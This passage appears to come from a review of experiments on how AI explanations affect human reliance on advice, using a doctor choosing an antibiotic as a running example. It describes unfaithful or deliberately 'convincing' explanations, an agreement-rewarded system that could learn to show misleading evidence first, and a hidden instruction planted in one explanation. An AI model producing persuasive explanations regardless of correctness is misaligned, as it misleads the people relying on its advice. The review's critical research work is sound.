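None of these tests shows whether an explanation would lead the doctor to give up ciprofloxacin when she should. To find out, researchers study people who have already chosen something other than what the AI recommends. These researchers rarely check whether the explanations are faithful. In several experiments, they set the advice in advance or generated it partly at random, so there was no real decision process for the explanation to describe.

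### Why researchers record a first choice

An experiment in *ADESSE* shows how much is lost when researchers don't record people's first choices. Twenty-eight people played taxi drivers in a city divided into squares, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning advised them where to drive next. Each person made twelve moves with each of two kinds of explanation. The standard kind was five maps showing how strongly each input had influenced the advice. The new kind combined a list of the inputs that mattered most to the agent's forecast of passenger demand, a map comparing demand with the number of free taxis, and arrows showing where the agent would send a taxi from every square.

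Players rated the new explanations higher and took 27% less time per move with them. The abstract also reports that they earned more points, but the difference (98.2 against 90.2) was not statistically significant. The researchers logged how often players followed the advice but did not publish the figure, and they never asked players where they would have driven without it. The results therefore can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

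The usual remedy is to have people decide alone, see the advice and any explanation, and then decide again. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) call this a two-step workflow. It shows who switched, but not whether the advice or the explanation caused the switch.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of an explanation by adding a third step. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Each person chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model.

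| | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All of the improvement came from the AI's answer, and the explanation only made people more confident. If Cohen and colleagues had shown the answer and the explanation together, they might have credited the explanation with a gain of almost 12 percentage points. A weakness of the design is that people had already committed to an answer twice by the third step, so some may have been reluctant to change again.

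Explanations helped more in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right six times in ten. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right. Participants didn't record a first choice, so the explanations may have changed people's minds or helped people who had no firm opinion to solve the problem.

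### Whether stating a choice makes people cling to it

Asking the doctor to enter "ciprofloxacin" before she sees the agent's recommendation could change how she responds to it. Spillner and colleagues summarise three earlier comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI than people who saw its recommendation from the start. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that a group of designs that included deciding first reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked these designs less. Green and Chen found in 2019 that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. These findings don't rule out a rise in under-reliance, because a person who resists wrong advice may also resist right advice.

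Confidence had a similar effect in the three-step puzzle experiment, where each additional point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Spillner and colleagues estimate that switching also fell by 18% with each doubling of the time spent on the first choice, and suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about in detail. The accuracy figures give little support to another explanation, that people who thought longer had better reasons to stay. First choices that took more than 20 seconds were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for those that took less than two seconds.

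*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgement, but clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had at first strongly disagreed.

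Researchers can measure a partial change of mind when people give numerical estimates. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average of 0.51 among pathologists, so one who first estimated 20 and then saw advice of 40 would typically settle near 30. The pathologists moved towards the advice whether doing so made their estimates better or worse. The doctor has to order one drug or the other, so she can't settle on an answer in between.

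These findings don't show how much of people's tendency to stick with their first choice comes from recording it and how much from having made it. The doctor had settled on ciprofloxacin before the agent said anything, and she would have a first choice even without a form to record it on. Only a comparison like Fogliato and colleagues', in which some people state a choice and others don't, gives direct evidence about the effect of recording it.

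### Learning which explanations change a person's mind

Chan and colleagues built Ardent, a system designed to learn which kinds of explanation each person finds convincing. When a person disagrees with the AI, Ardent shows them explanations one at a time, in an order it selects. The person never rates the explanations, so Ardent learns only from their final action.

To learn from that, it needs a model of how explanations change beliefs. The model starts from how strongly the person believes that each action is the best one. After she reads explanation e, her belief in each action a changes in proportion to a number q:

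new belief in a ∝ old belief in a × q(e, a)

Here q(e, a) stands for how likely she thinks she would be to see this explanation if a were the right action. Suppose the doctor gives each of the two antibiotics a probability of 0.5, and she thinks the explanation is ten times likelier to appear if ceftriaxone is right than if ciprofloxacin is. Her new belief in ceftriaxone is

(0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 10/11

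or about 91%. If she had started out 90% sure of ciprofloxacin, the same explanation would have raised her belief in ceftriaxone from 10% to only about 53%. The model assumes that she then chooses each drug with a probability equal to her belief in it, so even at 91% she would sometimes stay with ciprofloxacin.

The factor of ten is her opinion of the explanation, and it may be wrong. If the agent writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong recommendations, the true factor is one and the explanation should not change her belief. Ardent estimates her opinion because that determines her choice, but it has no way to correct a wrong opinion.

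Ardent keeps many guesses about a person's values of q. For each new case it picks one guess at random, favouring those that fit the person's past choices, and first shows the explanation that would be most convincing if that guess were right. Because the pick is random, Ardent keeps trying explanations it has little data on. In a simulation with two kinds of patient, simulated doctors were right 50% of the time about the kind they found hard. Explanations in random order raised this to 75%, while Ardent started at 75% and soon reached 95%. But Chan and colleagues designed the simulation so that no explanation could persuade a doctor to make a mistake. The simulation therefore tested how fast Ardent learns, but not what happens when it learns to persuade people of something false.

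The researchers then tried Ardent on 32 volunteers from their own institution, who had to say what was in 70 tiny, blurred photographs. The researchers had chosen many pictures that people or machines often get wrong. The AI could explain its answers in five ways. Two highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer, two showed similar pictures from the AI's training data, and one masked the area that would change the answer if hidden. One group saw the explanations in Ardent's order, one saw them in random order, and one saw only the kind that each person had picked as a favourite at the start.

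| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.5% |
| Machine alone | 50.0% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with their chosen favourite | 75.7% |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% |

People in the Ardent group also viewed 31.4% fewer explanations than those in the random group. The favourites did no better than random order, which suggests that people are poor judges of which explanations will help them.

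The accuracy result is surprising, because Ardent is designed to get people to agree with a machine that was wrong about half of the pictures. If it had persuaded people regardless of whether the machine was right, their accuracy would have fallen towards 50%, so they must have accepted the machine's answer mostly when it was right. If people's errors had been unrelated to the machine's, someone who chose the right answer whenever either they or the machine had it would have scored about 86%, not much more than the Ardent group did.

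The pictures probably explain this. In one example, a participant thought a blurred picture showed a ginger cat, the machine answered "frog", and a similar training picture of a frog convinced the participant that the machine might be right. After hearing the suggestion, a person can look at the blur again and see whether a frog fits. The doctor can't see which antibiotic will work by looking at the patient. When she can't check a suggestion, nothing would stop an agent trained in the same way from persuading her of its errors. Chan and colleagues didn't report separately how often people switched to right and to wrong answers, and each group contained only about ten people, so even the result for pictures needs repeating.

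To guard against manipulation, they let Ardent choose only among established explanation methods, which they expect to give some insight into the prediction and make nonsensical predictions easier to spot. Ardent therefore can't invent arguments, but it can still choose which explanation comes first. Suppose the machine mistakes a boat for a truck because it relied on a patch of sky. Highlighting would reveal this, while the similar training pictures would show several convincing trucks. A system rewarded for agreement would learn to show the trucks first. The person could ask for the highlighting afterwards, but participants asked for fewer explanations as the session went on, whichever order they saw. Established methods can also be unfaithful, as with the film-review classifier that highlighted only "disappointed".

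A safer version would reward an explanation when the final decision is correct. The hospital could do this when a later culture shows which drug was right, although it would learn more slowly and only from those patients. Ardent would still need a way to handle cases where both the doctor and the agent are wrong, since Chan and colleagues assume that at least one of them is right.

### Persuasive explanations that people barely read

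Spillner and colleagues ran a larger experiment and measured how long people spent on explanations. Their analysis covers 283 people, who each judged whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw a table with grades, fees and family background, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each item had contributed to the suggestion, as colours in the table, as a bar chart or as a long text.

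When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI was right for 11 of the 15 students, or about 73%, so people would have done at least as well by copying it every time.

The text and the bar chart made switching much more likely. Spillner and colleagues report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Compared with no explanation, the ratio was 6.54 for text and 4.94 for bar charts, while the ratio of 1.46 for coloured highlights was not statistically significant. With an odds ratio of 6.54, somebody who would otherwise switch 30% of the time would switch about 74% of the time, not six and a half times as often. The estimates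 are imprecise, and the true ratio for text could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 22.

Text mainly affected people with no previous experience with AI. For those with experience, the odds ratio fell to about 1.8. The table shows how often people gave up their first choice in three of the groups for which Spillner and colleagues report both figures.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
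|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The text persuaded inexperienced people to follow the AI's advice but did almost nothing to help them tell right advice from wrong. According to the switching formula, that helps only if the AI is right in most disagreements. Experienced people who read the text were better at telling right advice from wrong, but those who saw the bar chart followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. These comparisons are descriptive, and some rest on few cases.

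*The explanation makes sense* (2026) found a similar effect of length when people classified news articles with AI advice. The odds of changing a decision were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. Both results could mean that longer explanations contain better reasons, or that people take length as a sign of good reasons.

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the second decision in 44.8% of cases, so they cannot have studied every explanation. Decisions took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text, but much of that increase is the time it takes to read more words. When the AI agreed with their first choice, people took about half as long as when it disagreed. These times don't measure how hard people thought, which experiments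 with mazes examine more directly.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction. The researchers first took this to mean that hardly anyone had made an effort, but people who decided within two seconds were right as often as those who took longer. The instruction also accompanied the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so nobody needed the explanation. The result therefore shows that people skip explanations of advice they already accept, though a few may have read the instruction and refused to give a wrong answer. It doesn't show how carefully people read when the AI contradicts them.

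The comparison between formats has a more serious problem, because the formats were tested in two rounds with different systems. The first round, which included the highlights and the group without explanations, used no working AI. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and then calculated how well each item in the table fitted the preset answer. The second round, which included the text and the bar chart, used a real classifier, deliberately weakened to the same accuracy, and a standard method for dividing its prediction among the inputs. A difference between text and no explanation could therefore come from the text, the system or both.

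The text was the most persuasive format, but it contained more than the classifier's reasons. ChatGPT wrote it from the calculated contributions to the prediction and added plausible guesses about causes. In one case it suggested that the unemployment rate when a student enrolled showed a stable economy, which may have helped him find part-time work. The classifier had used the unemployment rate but had no data on part-time work.

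### Explaining only when trust is low

If explanations persuade people regardless of whether the advice is right, an agent might reserve them for people who are likely to reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea with members of the public answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, chose again and learned who had been right. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

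People's trust in the AI after one problem predicted how they responded to its advice on the next. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% when trust was higher. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI explain itself only when a person's trust was 4 or below. In those cases, the explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%.

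Giving an explanation every time worked less well, and it made the doctors' decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them. For people whose trust was 9 or 10, the AI instead gave reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.

A later experiment used a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, instead of the simulated AI for the science questions. Thirty people received no explanations, and another thirty received explanations that depended on their trust.

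| | No explanation | Explanation chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This comes close to what the hospital wants, an explanation that gets the doctor to reconsider good advice she was about to reject. But people who received an explanation in the main experiments also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, to encourage them to read it, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause alone reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, they did not try a pause after the advice, but they did show the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before it, which made no difference.

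The explanations in the main experiments could not have been faithful. A random draw decided whether the simulated AI would be right, and a different model, GPT-4o, had written an argument for every possible answer. GPT-4o was told to write a "convincing" explanation even if it did not believe the answer. In the experiment with Llama, the supporting explanation was a reasoning trace that the model had written while reaching the same answer. But Llama had produced ten traces for each question and given the most common answer, so no single trace could account for its final answer.

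To use this method in a hospital, the agent would need to know how much the doctor trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each exchange, such as how often the AI had been right recently. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none reliably predicted when trust was low or high, so the agent would have to ask the doctor. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a doctor may wait days for a laboratory result or never find out. Low trust may also be justified. If the doctor trusts an agent less because it is often wrong about pneumonia, the agent should not respond by arguing harder.

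### Explanations that address the person's mistake

An explanation may also teach the reader something she can use next time. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) with chess puzzles that required a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, or a pin, which stops a piece from moving because a more valuable one stands behind it. When a player made a wrong move during practice, an agent recommended the right one. One group received no explanation, another received an empty one that only restated the recommendation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

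Players then solved test puzzles without help. Their score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a player who needed two moves and 32 seconds scored 1/√64, or 0.125.

| | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

Players with empty explanations did better during practice than players with none, but their performance dropped the most when the help ended. On the test, the informative group scored significantly higher than the empty group, but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. Satisfaction did not differ between the groups, and players did not rate the informative explanations as having more explanatory power, so a designer who relied on a survey would have had no reason to prefer them.

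The experiment began with 108 players, but the researchers analyzed the test results of only 70 after removing unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts. They also wrote the explanations themselves rather than taking them from the agent. More importantly for advice, the recommended move was always right and the players already knew that their own had failed, whereas the doctor has no such signal when the agent disagrees with her.

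Telling a chess player that a recommended move "forks the king and rook" explains why that move is good, but not what was wrong with the player's own. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. They asked 628 people to choose one of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. A contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

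The researchers trained a model on other people's unaided choices to predict the likely mistake. For some participants, the explanation compared the AI's suggestion with this predicted mistake, and for others, with an exercise picked at random. Another group recorded their own choice first, and the explanation then compared the AI's suggestion with that choice. Everyone answered questions without help before and after working with the AI. The last column gives the later results, adjusted for the earlier ones.

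| | Right with the AI available | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Right afterwards without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with predicted mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with recorded choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw a comparison with the predicted mistake learned significantly more than those who saw the one-sided explanation. They also learned more than people who saw a comparison with a random exercise, who scored 41%, but that difference was only marginally significant. People who saw a comparison with their actual choice did not learn significantly more than those who saw the one-sided explanation, although this comparison should have worked best because the system no longer had to predict what they were thinking. They also felt less competent, less free to decide and less connected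 to the AI than people who saw a comparison with the predicted mistake.

No kind of explanation improved the decisions people made with the AI's help. Based on earlier research, Buçinca and colleagues had expected that people would be less likely to follow wrong advice if they recorded a choice first. They suggest that an explanation of why the person's choice was inferior was persuasive enough to cancel that benefit. If so, an agent that pointedly criticized the doctor's choice of ciprofloxacin could undo the protection she gained from deciding first.

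The over-reliance figures don't settle this, because they count every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, including answers from people who had already chosen it. Such people were probably common, because Buçinca and colleagues had the simulated AI make mistakes by suggesting the wrong exercise that their model of laypeople's choices rated most popular. The explanations of these mistakes were also unfaithful, because the program took the suggestion from that model but worked out its supposed advantages from a separate model of an expert's judgement.

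## Experiments on whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

In many experiments, researchers show people an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and ask whether it is right. The results show how often people accept right and wrong answers. Because people aren't asked for their own answer before seeing the system's, these experiments can't show whether an explanation changes anyone's mind.

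An explanation that only persuades raises both rates about equally, while one that helps people discriminate widens the gap between them.

### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could follow an argument about a problem but could seldom solve it themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very hard entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry for India's leading engineering colleges. Palod and colleagues chose these participants because people who can solve a problem don't need an explanation, so their judgements reveal little about the explanation.

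Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model, similar to what users of the leading commercial systems see
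- one-sided text, in which a different model argued after the fact that the answer was right
- two-sided text, in which that model argued both for and against the answer.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
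| One-sided text | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided text | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues found a wider gap between people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers with every kind of explanation than with none, and the gap was as wide with traces as with two-sided text. People who read traces accepted far more right answers than the answer-only group, while their acceptance rate for wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided text persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided text helps them tell the difference. The paper also describes two-sided text as the only format that improved both rates, but summaries and traces did too.

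A is how much more often people accepted right answers than the answer-only group did, and B is the same increase for wrong answers. The switching formula splits these changes into persuasion, (A + B)/2, and discrimination, (A − B)/2.

| | Persuasion | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| One-sided text | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Two-sided text | 0.0 | 7.3 |

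Two-sided text and traces both helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only traces made people agree more often overall. Because exactly half of the answers were right, agreeing more often did not in itself change the share of correct judgements. The two groups therefore tied at 60.4% correct, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group.

The tie would not hold if the AI were right more or less often. If people reacted to each format as they did here but nine in ten answers were right, readers of traces would judge 72% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided text 66%. If only one in five were right, readers of two-sided text would do better, judging 56% correctly compared with 52% for readers of traces.

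Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it is

false trust = wrong answers accepted / (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

For the answer-only group this is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%, the highest of the five. The figure was 43.9% for one-sided text, 43.6% for summaries, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided text. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but they measured the opposite. They acknowledge the high baseline in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. That may well explain why the answer-only group did little better than guessing, but it doesn't change the direction of the result.

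The results support one of their concerns. People who read one-sided text accepted the most wrong answers and were also the most likely to call their explanation helpful.

The experiment provides weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and hardly any about which kind helped most, because it was too small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall in accepted wrong answers with two-sided text, from 54.2% to 46.9%, amounts to about seven judgements. If every judgement were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups of this size. Only the rise in accepted right answers with traces exceeds that, and the rise with one-sided text falls just short. Chance could also change the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by about 19 points, and the largest change was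 14.8. The paper's main results include no significance tests.

### Why helpfulness ratings mislead

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided text scored highest, although the model that wrote it had played no part in producing the answer. Traces scored lowest, even though DeepSeek R1 had written them while producing its answers. The traces may or may not have been faithful.

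People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%, against 55.8%). Palod and colleagues caution against reading this as evidence in favour of poor explanations. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so people were usually right to distrust them. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since someone who had just rejected an answer was unlikely to rate its trace as helpful.

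Participants also rated their familiarity with each problem. The paper's summary recommends two-sided text for people who are unsure, and it worked best for those who thought they could solve the problem given time, with 64.0% of judgements correct. But for people who said they could not solve the problem at all, traces worked slightly better (58.9%) than two-sided text (56.7%), and the answer alone was worst (46.7%). People who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with two-sided text (61.5%), though this comparison rests on few judgements. Arguments against a correct answer might unsettle people who had rightly accepted it.

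### Larger experiments in which people agreed more

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. For each car, participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw an explanation of the verdict.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
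|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong verdicts | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in accepted right verdicts was statistically significant, but the fall in rejected wrong ones was not. Acceptance of wrong verdicts therefore went from 60.0% to 62.3%, and the net effect on correct decisions was

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

Mishra and colleagues do not count this as an improvement in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap in acceptance between the two grew by only 2.4 points, from 9.9 to 12.3, and the increase was not statistically significant. Mostly, people agreed a little more often with a system that was usually right. They would have been right 75% of the time by always agreeing, but even the best group managed only 66.9%. Participants rejected about twice as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so most of their overrides were mistakes.

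Mishra and colleagues also tested another way of revealing how the model reached its verdict. Along with the overall verdict, they showed some participants what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

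People treated agreement among the partial verdicts as evidence anyway. When they saw the partial verdicts, they accepted right overall verdicts more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but rejected wrong ones less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The change came from cars on which the partial verdicts agreed. When the partial verdicts conflicted, people decided much as they would have without seeing them. A hospital agent could have the same effect on a doctor by reporting that the laboratory results and the nurses' notes both favour ceftriaxone. Such agreement may be a good sign outside an experiment, but the hospital would have to check how often the agent is right when its sources agree and when they don't.

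In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more forceful explanations make matters worse. The 320 participants judged either whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, with predictions from GPT-4o that were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, so length can't account for differences between the styles.

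Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups, although they had expected more persuasive explanations to lower it. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive increased agreement less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, and they also slowed people's decisions.

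If a system is usually right, following it more often should improve people's accuracy, unless they do so in the cases where it is wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions as much as with right ones, and sometimes more. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

### A diagnosis experiment with gains and losses

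When people record a first opinion, researchers can see how an explanation affects those who were right at the start and those who were wrong. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. About half also saw the clinical reasons for the advice. The students' pay depended on how they divided the points, under a rule that rewarded honest estimates.

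Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a student assigns to the correct diagnosis. According to their abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases, so the average effect should be

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 3.16 − 1.22 ≈ 1.9 points

The paper reports an average of 3.2 points, which matches the estimates in its results section (a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4) but not those in its abstract. The main table contains a third pair, 6.3 and 4.9, which yields 3.3 points. All three pairs imply that explanations helped on average because the AI was usually right. But explanations would start to do harm if the AI were right less than about 52% of the time using the abstract's figures, or less than about 44% using the table's.

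The next table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis in two kinds of disagreement.

| | Before the advice | After advice without explanation | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |

The first row describes a doctor who is about to reject good advice. The recommendation alone raised her chance of ending up with the right view by 66 points, and the explanation raised it by another 13.8. The second row describes a doctor who should keep her own view. The recommendation alone lowered her chance of being right by 44 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14.4. The explanation's two effects are almost the same size, as they would be if it only made doctors more likely to follow the advice, whether right or wrong.

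Khanna and colleagues also inferred how accurate students believed the AI was. A student who initially gives each of the five diagnoses a 20% probability, and who knows the AI is right 73.4% of the time, should raise the probability of the AI's diagnosis to 73.4%. If she raises it to 90%, she is treating the AI as 90% accurate. A similar calculation works for other starting beliefs.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
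|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy without explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Implied accuracy with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Students overrated the AI even without explanations, though they gave wrong advice about 8 points less weight than right advice. Explanations led them to give more weight to both, and the difference was then 9 points, so the explanations made the advice more persuasive but barely helped students tell right advice from wrong.

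Stating the AI's uncertainty gave students only limited protection against wrong advice. Some students received the advice as a single diagnosis and others as a set of probabilities. When the advice was wrong and had no explanation, students who saw probabilities kept 18.2% on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Adding an explanation to the probabilities reduced the 18.2% to 11.6%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent story makes an uncertain recommendation seem firmer than it is. They propose explaining advice only when the AI's confidence is high, which would work only if the AI were usually right when its confidence was high.

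### Explaining every option

Explanations most clearly helped people tell right advice from wrong in the law school test experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where people who saw a language model's explanations were right more often than the AI. They could not have done this just by agreeing with the AI more often.

The table gives separate figures for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. The last column counts only people who chose the correct answer, because someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

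| | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The instructions to the language model may account for much of this. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to explain each of the four options in one or two sentences, including how it related to the argument in the question. When the model chose the wrong option, readers could still find a fair description of the right one. One-sided text about a hard exam problem does not include such a description.

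In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people visual puzzles and advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time, as it was on the law school questions. This time the AI explained only its top choice. People who saw these explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when the AI was wrong. For people who saw probabilities instead, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. None of the differences between kinds of support was statistically significant, and overall accuracy was about the same with every kind.

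The contrast suggests that a sentence or two on each plausible antibiotic would help the doctor more than a defence of ceftriaxone alone. It isn't proof, because the two experiments also differed in the task and the model. Written explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual puzzles, where the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. Each group also had only 20 people, all university students with scientific or technical backgrounds. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors on the law school questions uncorrected.

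### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

A reader may also reject wrong advice because she spots a faulty step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied whether the layout of the reasoning affects how well people spot such errors. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual research and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions and asked 50 people to find it.

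| Format | Chosen as favourite | Reported an error where there was none | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

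Plain steps had the fewest false alarms and the most errors found, and people rated them the easiest to understand. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats that serve them less well. The evidence for that preference is thin, since 13 people chose the plan and 11 chose plain steps. There were also few false alarms to compare, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the experiment. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three judgements.

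The differences in locating errors are larger, but the percentages come from different mixtures of problems because Lim and colleagues could plant errors in the factual problems in only two of the six formats. Still, people judged their own performance poorly. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, yet it produced the most false alarms.

A false alarm could lead the doctor to reject ceftriaxone because of a flaw that isn't there. Missing a real error matters only if the error affected the recommendation, and tests of AI systems with altered traces have found that a model can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Lim and colleagues tested whether people notice a bad step, but not whether they then reject a wrong answer.

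### Whether readers notice a false explanation

All these experiments varied the format or presence of explanations, but none measured whether the explanations were faithful. A few other experiments have varied whether the explanations were true.

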